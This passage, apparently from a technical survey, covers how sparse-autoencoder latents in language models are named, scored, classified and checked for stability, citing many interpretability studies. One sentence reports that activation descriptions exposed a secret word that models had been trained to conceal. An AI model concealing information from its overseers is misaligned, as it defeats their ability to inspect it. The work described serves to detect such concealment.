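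Chen found little sign that the language models had used this shortcut, though few test items could have revealed it. The problem is that a score of 0.9 on such a test doesn't require a good name. Chen recommends reporting each score beside the best score that any rule can get without the name, and repeating the test with the names shuffled between latents. On passages cropped at random positions, one scoring model's predictions had a correlation of 0.331 with the true activations when it used the real names, and 0.013 when it used shuffled ones. (Even this would not show that the latents reflect anything the network learned, since Chen cites work in which names also scored well for dictionaries trained on random transformers.)

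The score of an individual latent is also noisy. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) rescored the same latents while changing the source of text, the random draw of passages, the describing model or the wording of the name. For simulation scores on a small model, the random draw of passages accounted for 59 per cent of the variance and the type of dictionary for less than 7 per cent. On most tests, the ten best latents in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as two random sets would. Average scores stayed fairly stable, which hid the noise in individual scores. Detection was the steadiest test. Fuzzing, which agreed best with human ratings in the comparison by Paulo and colleagues, was unreliable under every change, even rewording the name.

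The average score over hundreds of latents may therefore be usable even when the score of a single latent is not. Anyone who selects latents by score should first repeat the test on several draws.

### Sensitivity

Scores based on stored passages can also miss a fault in the latent itself. A latent may be active only in passages about harmful requests and still be inactive in many such passages. To measure how often this happens, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, gave a language model 15 passages that activated a latent and had the model write ten new ones with the same properties. The latent's *sensitivity* is the fraction of new passages that activate it.

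The researchers deliberately left the name out of the prompt because, when text written from a name fails to activate a latent, the problem could be either the name or the latent. In early trials, adding automatically generated names to the prompt made the new text less likely to activate the latent, apparently because some names were too general.

Tian and colleagues tested latents from a million-latent dictionary for Gemma 2 2B and found that most had high sensitivity. But of 1,347 latents with an interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 responded to half of the new passages or fewer, and 23 responded to a fifth or fewer. Poorly written passages don't explain the failures. Human raters who did not know where each passage came from judged 79 per cent of the passages that failed to activate the latent indistinguishable from the activating examples, compared with 83 per cent of those that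 did activate it.

Average sensitivity was between 0.92 and 0.94 in dictionaries with 65,000 latents, and between 0.85 and 0.87 in those with a million. These figures cover only latents that were fairly common and stayed active when the passages were shortened, a restriction that excluded 79 per cent of the sample from the largest dictionaries. Low sensitivity limits what an ablation can show, because removing a latent that responds to a fifth of harmful requests shows only how the model handles that fifth.

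### Naming a latent by its effect

A language model's last step multiplies the residual stream by the *unembedding* matrix $W_U$, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score called a *logit*. A higher logit means a higher probability. Multiplying a latent's decoder direction $d_i$ by the same matrix shows which tokens the latent promotes directly:

$$w = W_U \,\text{norm}(d_i)$$

Here "norm" is the rescaling the model applies before this step. A language model can then write a name from the tokens with the highest and lowest values in $w$. The method needs no text and only one matrix multiplication, but it ignores everything later layers do with the latent, so it works worst in early layers. A second method sets the latent to a high value while the network runs and records which logits change most.

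Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, compared names from both methods with names based on activating passages. In their output test, they strengthened a latent while the model wrote text, did the same with two random latents, and had a judge pick which of the three sets of text fitted the first latent's name. For residual-stream latents in Gemma 2, the judge picked correctly 49 per cent of the time with names based on passages and 57 per cent with names based on $w$, compared with a third expected from guessing.

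Names based on passages did better on the input test, which a name passes if sentences written to fit it activate the unit more, on average, than neutral sentences do. For neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the pass rate was 86 per cent for names based on passages and 71 per cent for names based on $w$. Names based on both kinds of evidence usually did best on both tests.

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, used only the weights, but more of them than are needed to find the promoted tokens. They also calculated which input tokens match a latent's encoder row, and multiplied $d_i$ by the query and key matrices of each attention head in the next layer. The query result shows how an active latent changes what its position attends to, and the key result shows how much attention that position receives from later ones.

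About a quarter of the latents in two Gemma 2 models promoted a coherent group of tokens, by thresholds that Liu and Deng calibrated by hand. In Llama 3.1 8B, almost none did in the first layers, but more than half did in the last. Matches with input tokens became less common in later layers, so early latents mostly recognised tokens and late ones mostly predicted them. Other latents had strong links to attention heads without matching any recognisable group of tokens. A procedure that names every latent after a topic would give these latents misleading names.

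### Ablation and steering

The tokens in $w$ are only a prediction of what a latent does. Researchers check it by ablation and steering. If latent $i$ has activation $f_i$ in a given passage and steering sets it to $m$, the two changes to the residual stream are:

$$\text{ablation: } h \leftarrow h - f_i d_i \qquad\qquad \text{steering: } h \leftarrow h + (m - f_i)\, d_i$$

Ablation tests whether the network relies on the latent in that passage, while steering tests what the latent can make the network do, possibly at strengths that never occur naturally.

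Liu and Deng ablated latents that seemed to promote a particular token and compared each with another latent of similar size, active at the same position. In 88 to 100 per cent of pairs, depending on the layer, ablating the first latent changed the token's logit more than ablating the comparison latent did. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1, against at most 0.13 for the comparison latents. Ablation also confirmed most of the predicted effects on attention. All these tests used the passage that activated the latent most, so weaker activations could have different effects.

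When steering, $m$ is hard to choose because strong enough steering can make the model repeat the same few words, which makes almost any latent easy to name. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare latents at equal strength, measured by how far steering shifts the model's predictions. In this comparison, latents with low fuzzing scores had slightly higher scores for their effects on average. One of these, latent 157, had a detection score of only 0.6, where guessing gives 0.5, but activating it makes the model write words associated with reputation.

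A name that accurately describes the text that activates a feature can still fail to describe what the feature does. Huang and others, cited by Gur-Arieh and colleagues, studied neurons that GPT-4 had named from the text that activated them, and found that the neurons had no causal influence on the concepts in their names.

### Public entries and latents with two names

Neuronpedia, the largest of the public databases discussed here, offered search over 50 million latents and other vectors in late 2026. Neuronpedia's *Introduction* also lists 8.6 million neurons from 10 models and more than 36,000 attention heads from 37. The address of an entry consists of the model, the dictionary and the latent's number. As Neuronpedia's *SAE Features* page explains, a typical entry shows:

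- one or more names, some with scores, and the method and model that produced them
- the passages that activate the latent most
- the tokens it promotes and suppresses
- how often it is active
- a box for testing the latent on new text

Users can add their own names for features, vote on existing ones and leave comments. They can also steer many of the models through the site.

Neuronpedia entries vary a lot in completeness. One latent of GPT-2 small has two names, each written by a different language model. The first is about achieving a high score, and the second is about the word "scored", especially in sports. An entry for Gemma 3 27B has no name, but it records that the site searched 238,145 prompts from two collections of chats for activations. These prompts are not the data that trained Gemma 3, which matters when asking about the feature's origin.

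The name and the promoted tokens in an entry can suggest different roles for a feature. One Neuronpedia latent, named "documentation links and related topics", promotes "Introduction", "Concepts" and "Installation" and suppresses "documentation" and "official". It may be active where a list of documentation pages is about to continue, and help to predict the next title. The entry shows no activating passages, so a researcher would have to test this explanation on new text.

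Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a latent that is active in passages about business competition and promotes words connected with war. Together, the two descriptions suggest "war" as in "trade war" or "bidding war". They compared both kinds of name for 100 latents whose names had passed the input and output tests:

| How the two names were related | Share |
|---|---|
| Similar | 41% |
| Each describes a different part of one function | 23% |
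| The output name is a more general version of the input name | 23% |
| No clear relation | 13% |

When the input and output names differ, the entry should keep both and label them. For the input name, it should give the source of the passages and an error rate on near misses. For the output name, it should say whether the name comes from the weights alone or from an intervention, and the strength of any intervention. If one name fails its test, as the input name nearly does for latent 157, it is better to leave that name blank than to broaden the other name to cover both.

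Keeping both names also helps researchers investigate how training produced a latent. Training rewards a network for predicting the next token, so the business latent may have formed more because of phrases such as "trade war" than because of business writing in general. A researcher who had only the input name would probably search the wrong part of the training data. The output name suggests a better place to look, though it doesn't show that those phrases produced the latent.

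### Training a model to describe activations

All these methods name one unit at a time. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a model to describe a whole activation in words. The method uses two networks. The first, the *verbaliser*, is a copy of the model under study that takes in an activation in place of a token and writes a description of it. The second, the *reconstructor*, is trained to rebuild the activation from that description alone. The English description plays the same role as the latents in a sparse autoencoder.

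As *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) recounts, training was unstable when both networks started as plain copies of the model. They first learn from summaries, written by Claude, of the text that came before each activation. Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that let the reconstructor get close to the original:

$$\text{reward} = -\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2$$

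The reward depends on whether the description identifies the activation, which an inaccurate description can do. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites early evidence from Slava Chalnev, who developed the method independently. Chalnev's descriptions identified the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7 per cent of the time, but simple linear probes were better at classifying the same activations. Chalnev took the first result mostly as a sign that the two networks were working together, rather than proof that the descriptions were good.

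A stricter test uses facts that the researchers know but that the model's output does not include. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses English essays by native speakers of nine different languages to check whether descriptions of the activations reveal the writer's native language. The test also asks the model directly, in 32 wordings, to see whether its answers identify the language. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used models that had learned to conceal a secret word. Descriptions of how their activations differed from the original model's revealed the word in most cases.

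Each of these descriptions covers a single activation on a single input, so they don't replace catalogue entries. A researcher can use the descriptions to form a hypothesis about what the network represents, but needs a direction, a latent or some other reusable unit to test that hypothesis by ablation.

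## Classifying features and describing how they combine

A list of a million named latents is hard to use until someone organizes it. Researchers sort features by what they respond to, what they do to the output, how abstract they are, which layer they occur in and whether they recur in other networks. These criteria can put the same feature in quite different classes. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley et al., 2024) describes neurons that are most active just before a year such as 1970. Their output weights lower the probability of year tokens, though anyone sorting by response would guess that they help to predict years.

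Biologists also sort by shared history. They don't group bats and birds together based on their wings, because the wings evolved separately. Researchers could likewise group a neural network's features by the data or the stage of training that produced them. The schemes below sort features by appearance (what a feature responds to) or by function, and give at most hints about history.

### The neuron families of InceptionV1

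In *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) manually sorted all 1,056 neurons in the first five layers of that image classifier into families such as line detectors, curve detectors and colour-contrast detectors. They grouped neurons that seemed similar, based on the images that excite each neuron and its connections to the layers before and after, without a formal rule for membership. They analysed some neurons in enough depth to fill an article but spent only a few minutes on others.

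They called the families "ad-hoc, human defined collections" and suspected that only some of them were real. The fifth layer was the hardest to sort into families, because some of its neurons seemed to be a step towards detecting an animal's body parts but still responded to much else.

An automatic rule would have been more consistent, but it can only choose among categories that someone supplies. The overview mentions Net Dissect, which labels each neuron with the concept it correlates with best in a set of labelled images. Net Dissect's best match for one neuron was "cat", though the neuron appeared to detect whiskers pointing left.

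The families mostly group features by appearance, which sometimes doesn't match their function. For example, the triangle detectors respond to triangles, but later layers often use them just to detect several edges at once. The overview also suggests that gradient descent creates an early feature only if later features can use it, so the boundary detectors in the fifth layer may be the reason the fourth layer has neurons that detect a change from fine to coarse texture. This is plausible, but it is inferred from the finished weights, and testing it would take a retraining experiment.

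The families also depended on whether the unit was a single neuron or a sparse autoencoder feature. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports that training sparse autoencoders on the same early layers revealed additional curve detectors, which fill gaps between the orientations that single neurons cover.

### Recurring neurons in GPT-2

Gurnee and colleagues started from recurrence. They took five copies of GPT-2 medium that differed only in their random seed and ran 100 million tokens through each. For every neuron $i$ in the first copy, they found the most strongly correlated neuron in each of the other copies $m$ and calculated an *excess correlation*:

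$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{4} \sum_{m} \Big( \max_j \rho_{ij}^{m} - \max_j \bar\rho_{ij}^{m} \Big)$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation with a real neuron and $\bar\rho$ is the correlation with a random mixture of the neurons in a layer. Subtracting $\bar\rho$ shows whether individual neurons match, since two layers could hold the same information without any single neuron having a counterpart. A neuron counts as universal if $\varrho_i$ exceeds 0.5, a threshold the researchers admit has no principled basis. Only 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3 per cent) passed, compared with about 4 per cent in the smaller GPT-2.

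The team then read through many of these neurons and wrote several hundred automated tests to sort them into families. Each test marks the tokens with some property, such as containing a digit, and measures how much of the variance in the neuron's activation the property explains:

$$1 - \frac{(1-\beta)\,\sigma^2(v \mid y=0) + \beta\,\sigma^2(v \mid y=1)}{\sigma^2(v)}$$

where $v$ is the activation, $y$ marks the property and $\beta$ is the share of tokens that have it. Suppose that a tenth of tokens have the property. A neuron that reads 2 on all of them and 0 elsewhere scores 1. If it reads 2 on only half of them, the total variance is 0.19, the variance left within the two groups is 0.10, and the score falls to 0.47.

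The most common family of neurons responds to one particular word or part of a word. Other families respond to the previous token, the position in the text, a grammatical category or a topic. Topics were the hardest to test because the tests need labelled text, so many neurons that a person could interpret were not assigned to a family.

A separate classification sorts neurons only by the distribution of their output weights' effects across the vocabulary. *Prediction neurons* strongly promote a small, coherent set of tokens, and *suppression neurons* strongly suppress such a set. *Partition neurons* promote one large part of the vocabulary and suppress the rest, for example separating tokens that begin with a space from those that don't. Prediction neurons become more common from about the middle of the network, but suppression neurons outnumber them at the very end.

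Gurnee and colleagues found two further roles that would not show up in this distribution. One neuron in the last layer hardly changes which tokens rank highest but makes the whole prediction less certain. Some other neurons make an attention head attend to the first token of the text, which effectively switches the head off.

Of the principles for classifying features, recurrence is the most closely related to how training produced them, because a neuron that forms from five different starting points probably doesn't depend on any one of them. But the five copies shared their data, architecture and training procedure, so the result can't show which of these mattered. Recurrence does pick out neurons that matter to the model, since *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), a follow-up on five models, reports that ablating the universal neurons significantly increased the loss.

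### Latents that are active much of the time

In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) classified the *dense latents* of Gemma 2 2B, which are active on more than a tenth of tokens. Google DeepMind's team later removed such latents with a penalty on frequent activation. To test whether dense latents were an artifact of the autoencoder, Sun and colleagues deleted their directions from the activations and trained a new autoencoder. It learned almost no dense latents. Deleting the directions of an equal number of ordinary latents had no such effect. The network's own activations therefore seem to contain something dense, which a penalty on frequent activation may hide.

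The researchers proposed six classes, most of which have a numerical rule that a program can apply:

| Class | Rule for membership | Sorts by |
|---|---|---|
| Position | rank correlation above 0.4, in either direction, with the distance from the start of the text, paragraph or sentence | response |
| Context-binding | long stretches of activity whose topic differs between texts; steering and a language model judge as a check | response and effect |
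| Nullspace | more than 0.2 of the encoder vector's length in ten directions that the unembedding nearly ignores | weights |
| Alphabet | at least 90 of the 100 most promoted or most suppressed tokens begin with the same letter | effect |
| Meaningful-word | activity that is fairly predictable from whether the token is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb | response |
| PCA | direction close to the one along which activations vary most | geometry |

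More than half of the dense latents fit none of these categories. The position latents that track sentences and paragraphs are mostly in early layers, context-binding latents in the middle, and alphabet latents at the end.

Context-binding latents are a problem for any catalogue that gives each latent one name. They often come in pairs with opposite directions. One pair seemed to separate facts about casinos from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from press conferences in another. Steering towards one member of the pair made the model write about the topic associated with that member in the same text. When the judge compared the new writing with examples from other texts, it usually couldn't tell which member the steering had favoured. Sun and colleagues suggest that such a pair tracks the current topic, though they can't rule out a constant meaning that is hard to put into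 words.

An entry should record the rule behind its class, because two classes can share a name but follow different rules. The alphabet latents change the probability of the next token, whereas neurons in Gurnee and colleagues' "alphabet" family respond when the current token is a particular letter or begins with it, so the two classes could have no members in common.

Liu and Deng used their weight-based query and key results to estimate how much attention each latent would give every other latent, and used these estimates to define two more classes. A *query specialist* gives more than 95 per cent of its attention in some head to just ten latents. A *key hub* receives, on average, more than 25 per cent of the attention of the ten latents that attend to it most. In each set of their ablation tests, removing a query specialist changed attention, at the median, at least 43 times as much as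 removing a comparison latent did. For key hubs, the ratio was at least 9.

In Gemma 2, the number of these specialized features rose and fell with a period of two layers. The model alternates between layers that attend only to nearby tokens and layers that attend to the whole text, so the architecture probably influenced which features formed where. Llama 3.1 did not show this pattern.

### Abstractness, splitting and absorption

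The share of features in each class also depends on the dictionary. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, trained several dictionaries on one layer of Qwen3.5-9B-Base, with the same text and the same number of latents. They called a latent high-level if at least six of ten passages that strongly activated it shared a stable concept, and no surface rule, such as a fixed phrase, was enough to explain the activity. A language model judged the latents without knowing which method had produced them. In an ordinary dictionary, 17.2 per cent of latents passed, compared with 34.8 per cent in a dictionary that encoded activations averaged over stretches of 32 to 512 tokens, so neither figure can be taken as the share of abstract features in the network.

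In *splitting*, a larger dictionary replaces one latent with several narrower ones. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found one latent for tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens starting with a capital "L". To detect such cases, they predicted a token's first letter from the best single latent, then from the best two, and so on. They counted a split if an extra latent raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by more than 0.03.

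Splitting does little harm, since a researcher can find both latents and combine them. *Absorption* is harder to notice. Chanin and colleagues examined a latent in layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B, number 6510, that is active on most tokens starting with "S" but not on "short". Another latent, number 1085, is active on "short" and its variants, and its decoder direction includes a small "starts with S" component. This component is about a fifth as large as in latent 6510, but latent 1085 was about five times as active, so the total contribution was similar. Ablating latent 1085 greatly reduced the model's preference for the correct first letter, but ablating it had no significant effect once the "starts with S" component had been removed from its direction.

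The sparsity penalty favors this arrangement. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) argues this using two perpendicular unit vectors. $w_1$ stands for "starts with S" and $w_2$ for whatever else is special about "short", so the activation for "short" is $w_1 + w_2$.

| | Latent 1 on "short" | Latent 2 on "short" | L1 penalty | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate latents, $w_1$ and $w_2$ | 1 | 1 | $2\lambda$ | 0 |
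| Absorption: latent 2 has direction $(w_1+w_2)/\sqrt{2}$ | 0 | 1.41 | $1.41\lambda$ | 0 |

The two dictionaries behave identically on every other word that starts with "S". Absorption therefore uses fewer active latents without reducing accuracy whenever one feature occurs only together with another. Chanin and colleagues confirmed this in a toy model with four known features. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. When one feature could occur only alongside another, more general feature, the latent for the general feature did not activate if both were present.

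They found absorption in every language model dictionary they tested, and more of it in wider and sparser ones. Their measure probably underestimates absorption, because it counts only cases where the main latents are completely inactive and a single other latent dominates. It also stops working after layer 17, by which point attention has moved the spelling information to another position.

One possible objection is that the measure uses a trained probe as its standard for "starts with S". *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* points out that a dictionary can disagree with a list of intended features and still describe the model correctly. The ablation of latent 1085 answers this objection for one latent in one dictionary, where the missing component clearly affected the output.

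Absorption may explain some of the low-sensitivity latents that Tian and colleagues found. It also makes it harder to tell how features changed during training. If each checkpoint has its own dictionary, and a latent for words starting with "S" stops firing on "short" between two checkpoints, the difference may come from the dictionaries rather than from any change in the network.

### Nested dictionaries

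Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, changed the loss to discourage both effects. A *Matryoshka* autoencoder, named after the nested Russian dolls, contains several dictionaries, each of which includes all the smaller ones. Every one of them must reconstruct the activation without help from the latents outside it:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \Big\lVert h - b_{\text{dec}} - \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(h)\, d_i \Big\rVert^2 + \alpha \mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

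In their main experiment the sizes $\mathcal{M}$ ran from 2,048 to 65,536 latents. The last term is the one that keeps latents from dying.

In the example of "short", suppose that the smallest dictionary contains latent 1 but not latent 2. If latent 1 is active, the small dictionary reconstructs everything except $w_2$, and its squared error is 1. If latent 1 is inactive, the small dictionary reconstructs nothing, and the error is 2. Absorption now increases the error, and this increase outweighs the gain in sparsity unless the pressure for sparsity is very strong. The first latents must be useful on their own, so they tend to become general, and later ones can specialise.

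In Gemma 2 2B, with an average of 40 active latents per token, the nested dictionary had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for an ordinary dictionary. It also represented each first letter with a single latent, while the ordinary dictionary used about three. The nested dictionary had two modest drawbacks. It explained 70 per cent of the variance instead of 72, and it took about 50 per cent longer to train.

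A latent's place in the nesting may indicate how general it is, but the nesting isn't a reliable hierarchy. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) set requirements for a hierarchy, such as that "tennis" should be active whenever "tennis racket" is, and that the two should grow stronger together. They tested several kinds of autoencoder on images and found that absorption still damaged the hierarchies. Sometimes the absorption was milder, and the general latent stayed active but weakened as the specific one strengthened. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that nesting doesn't guarantee that another training run will produce the same latents.

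### Groups of latents and curved representations

Some latents jointly represent one thing, and the simplest such group is a pair. A latent can't have a negative activation, so an autoencoder needs two latents to cover both directions along a line. Sun and colleagues found that most latents active on more than 30 per cent of tokens had a near-exact opposite. A catalogue lists such a pair as two entries, though the network may have only one feature.

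Larger groups can form curves. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, gave Llama 3.1 8B sentences that differed only in a day, a colour, a temperature or some other value that varies by degrees. The activations for the days of the week lay around a loop. They call such a smooth, low-dimensional shape a *manifold*, though they acknowledge that it may not meet the strict mathematical definition. To test the manifold's function, they moved an activation gradually from the centre of the "Wednesday" points to the centre of the "Thursday" points, and the probabilities of the relevant output tokens changed smoothly.

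The team, most of whom work at the interpretability company Goodfire, describe three ways in which a dictionary can represent a shape like this. Take seven days spaced evenly around a circle:

- In *shattering*, each day has its own latent, and only one of the seven is active at a time.
- In *compact capture*, two latents serve all seven days. One gives the horizontal position and the other the vertical, with a constant added so that neither reading is negative.
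- In *dilution*, many latents each cover an overlapping part of the circle. Several are active for any one day, and no small group accounts for the whole.

Bhalla and colleagues trained autoencoders on artificial mixtures of known shapes and got three outcomes, depending on how many latents were active per input. With very few, the autoencoder shattered the shapes; with about four, it captured them compactly; and with many, it diluted them. In Llama they found dilution, since reconstructing a shape well took many more latents than the shape had dimensions. For calendar years, most autoencoders had some latents that tracked the last digit, becoming active once a decade, and others that carried information about the decade.

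Accurate names for individual latents can still leave out the shape the latents form together. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* describes two latents on the temperature curve, one named for cold weather and its effects and the other for extreme heat. A catalogue sorted by topic might never connect them, and changing only one may move the activation off the curve instead of along it.

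To find such groups without knowing the concept in advance, a researcher needs a measure of which latents belong together. The angle between decoder directions is an obvious choice, but latents covering different parts of a curve can point in quite different directions. Simply counting how often two latents are active together has the opposite weakness, since topics that often share a page also produce high counts. Bhalla and colleagues therefore fitted an *Ising model*, borrowed from the physics of magnets. With $s_i = 1$ if latent $i$ is active and $-1$ if not,

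$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\, s_i s_j + \sum_i h_i s_i\Big)$$

The term $h_i$ accounts for how often each latent is active. $J_{ij}$ measures how strongly two latents tend to occur together or exclude each other, after accounting for all the other latents. Strong exclusion also counts as a connection, because when the days of the week are shattered into separate latents, the "Monday" and "Tuesday" latents are never active together.

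The Ising measure correctly grouped nine latents from three known shapes. So did a simpler measure, the probability that one latent is active given that another is, but decoder angle did not. The test was small, but it is a reason not to assume that latents with similar directions form a family. When run on a whole dictionary, the method also found an unexpected group of latents related to measurement error and imprecision in scientific text.

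These groups come from patterns of activity, so they sort by appearance, and only steering along the curve shows that the network uses it. They may still be a better unit than single latents for investigating history. Bhalla and colleagues cite work by Karkada and others that connects such shapes to symmetries in the statistics of the data. An explanation of that kind would apply to the whole week at once, however the dictionary had divided it. (Another line of work groups a network's parts by how they respond to changes in the data, which comes closer to sorting by history.)

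### Attribution graphs

A group of latents may also carry out a computation in stages. An *attribution graph*, the kind of map that the *Circuit Tracing* method draws, shows these stages for one prompt. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active transcoder latents, the part of the computation that the transcoders fail to reproduce, and the likely output tokens. An arrow gives the direct contribution of one node to another. If latent $s$ has activation $f_s$ and writes along $d_s$, and a later latent $t$ at the same position reads along $e_t$, the contribution through the residual stream is

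$$A_{s \to t} = f_s \; e_t^\top d_s$$

An activation of 3 and a product $e_t^\top d_s$ of 0.2 add 0.6 to the later latent's reading. Other arrows pass through attention heads.

Even a short prompt can activate hundreds of latents, so researchers remove the weak nodes and arrows and then group similar latents by hand. If a prompt mentions Dallas, for instance, five latents might respond to Texas in slightly different contexts, and the researcher would draw them as a single node called "Texas". Grouping undoes some of the splitting that the dictionary introduced.

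The researcher groups latents partly by their names, which usually describe appearance, and partly by whether they have similar arrows in and out, which is evidence of function. An intervention can then test the group. If suppressing all five "Texas" latents lowers the probability of "Austin", and substituting latents for California raises "Sacramento", the group plays roughly the role its name suggests. Without such a test, the label mostly reflects one person's judgement, and another researcher might have grouped the latents differently. The graphs can also be unstable.

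A group of latents that suits one prompt may be wrong for another. The latents for lowercase "l" and capital "L" belong together when the task is to name a word's first letter, but they need separate nodes when the next word might start a sentence. The model may also have learned them from different training text, since capitals are common in names and headings, but the graph would not show whether it did.

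## Checking whether an entry reflects the network or the method

A latent can have an accurate name and a place in an attribution graph and still exist because of the random weights its dictionary started from. Searching the network's training data for its cause would then waste time. The simplest check is to retrain the dictionary from different random weights and see whether the latent reappears.

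### Retraining with another seed

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two dictionaries of 32,768 latents each on one MLP of Pythia-160M, a small language model with public training data. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order for both dictionaries and varied only the initial weights.

Latents have no natural order, so latent 157 in one dictionary needn't correspond to latent 157 in the other. Paulo and Belrose matched them with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones). They paired the latents once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. A latent counted as shared if it had the same partner both times and a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

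Only 42 per cent of the latents were shared. For dictionaries of 131,000 latents trained on an MLP of Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 per cent. Even with nine Pythia dictionaries, about 35 per cent of the latents in each had no match in the other eight. Longer training increased the overlap, while larger dictionaries and a higher number of active latents reduced it.

A match at a cosine of 0.7, an angle of about 46 degrees, is very unlikely to be due to chance, because two random directions in a space with 768 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.04.

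Latents without a match can still look convincing. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its name had a detection score of 0.865. The latent it was paired with in the other dictionary had a cosine similarity to it of about 0.10 and was active on characters inside longer words, often in other languages.

Anyone comparing public dictionaries should check which seeds they were trained with. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that all the dictionaries in the original Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed, which could make them look more alike than dictionaries with different seeds would.

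Good reconstruction can't replace this check. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, varied the amount of data instead of the seed and compared each dictionary with one trained on 500 million tokens. For Gemma 2 2B, dictionaries trained on 25 to 50 million tokens preserved the model's predictions nearly as well as the full one, but far fewer of their latents matched:

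| Training tokens | Same partner by encoder and decoder | Also a cosine above 0.7 in both |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 67% | 2% |
| 25 million | 80% | 17% |
| 50 million | 83% | 29% |

The middle column may overstate the agreement on partners. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print for another dictionary type, the latent has the same number in both dictionaries, which suggests that the runs started from the same weights. If so, some of the agreement could be left over from initialisation.

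Neither study gives an individual latent a reliable score. To get one, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, 2026) trained 96 TopK dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2. For each latent, they counted how many of the other 95 dictionaries contained a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to its own. About 52 per cent of latents recurred in at least 95 per cent of the runs, and about 10 per cent recurred in at most 5 per cent. More training improved stability only up to a point, and about 8 per cent of latents were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

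The unstable latents were active less often, and their names mostly described surface patterns such as fragments of words. Removing them damaged reconstruction and next-token prediction much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable latents.

Stability also depends on the type of autoencoder. In the same tests, dictionaries with ReLU and an L1 penalty had almost no unstable latents, but they explained 83 per cent of the variance, compared with 89 per cent for TopK at the same sparsity. A stable latent can still be an artifact of the method. The sparsity penalty encourages absorption whatever the seed, so a latent for "short" that has absorbed "starts with S" could well recur in every run.

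### Unstable latents in a stable subspace

The network may still contain what a latent describes even if the latent fails to recur across runs. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this idea on artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty pointed in general directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. Dictionaries recovered the 80 almost every time. A latent for one of the 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of runs, because many different sets of directions describe a crowded plane about equally well. The dictionaries still recovered roughly the same plane across runs.

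Gerasimov and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-2. The main directions spanned by one run's unstable latents accounted for another run's unstable latents almost as well as for the first run's. This is good evidence that the instability isn't pure noise. But the shared region is far too big to serve as a catalogue entry, because its effective dimension was about 60 per cent of the whole activation space, compared with 80 per cent for the stable latents. They also note that their results don't prove that every unstable latent arises this way.

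Paulo and Belrose conclude, more modestly, that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations, not a list of the features the network truly uses. That is enough for many purposes. If steering along a latent reliably changes the output, it doesn't matter that another dictionary would have offered a different latent. It matters more when explaining how training produced a latent. If the latent is one of many equally good ways to divide a plane, training may explain why the network uses that plane, but the choice of direction within it came from the dictionary.

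### An untrained network as a baseline

The next check is to run the same method on a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues did this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They tested the models with their starting weights, and again with the trained weights replaced by random numbers of the same average size and spread. As a control, they fed a trained model fresh noise in place of each token, so the same word never produced the same input twice.

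In the largest model, the fuzzing scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control scored near chance. In the smallest models, the randomised versions scored lower than the trained ones, consistent with an earlier result by Bricken and colleagues for one-layer transformers.

A random network can score well because it still turns the same word into a similar vector each time. A dictionary can therefore find latents that are active on a single word, and these are easy to name. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens:

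$$H = -\sum_v \pi(v) \ln \pi(v)$$

where $\pi(v)$ is the share of the latent's activity that falls on token $v$. A latent active on only one token has $H = 0$, and one spread evenly over eight has $H = \ln 8 \approx 2.1$. In trained networks, $H$ rose from layer to layer. In randomised ones it was usually lower and didn't rise.

Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average naming score doesn't show that a dictionary has found anything the network learned. They recommend routinely comparing trained networks with randomised ones and measuring how abstract the latents are. They still think some latents from trained networks clearly come from learned computation.

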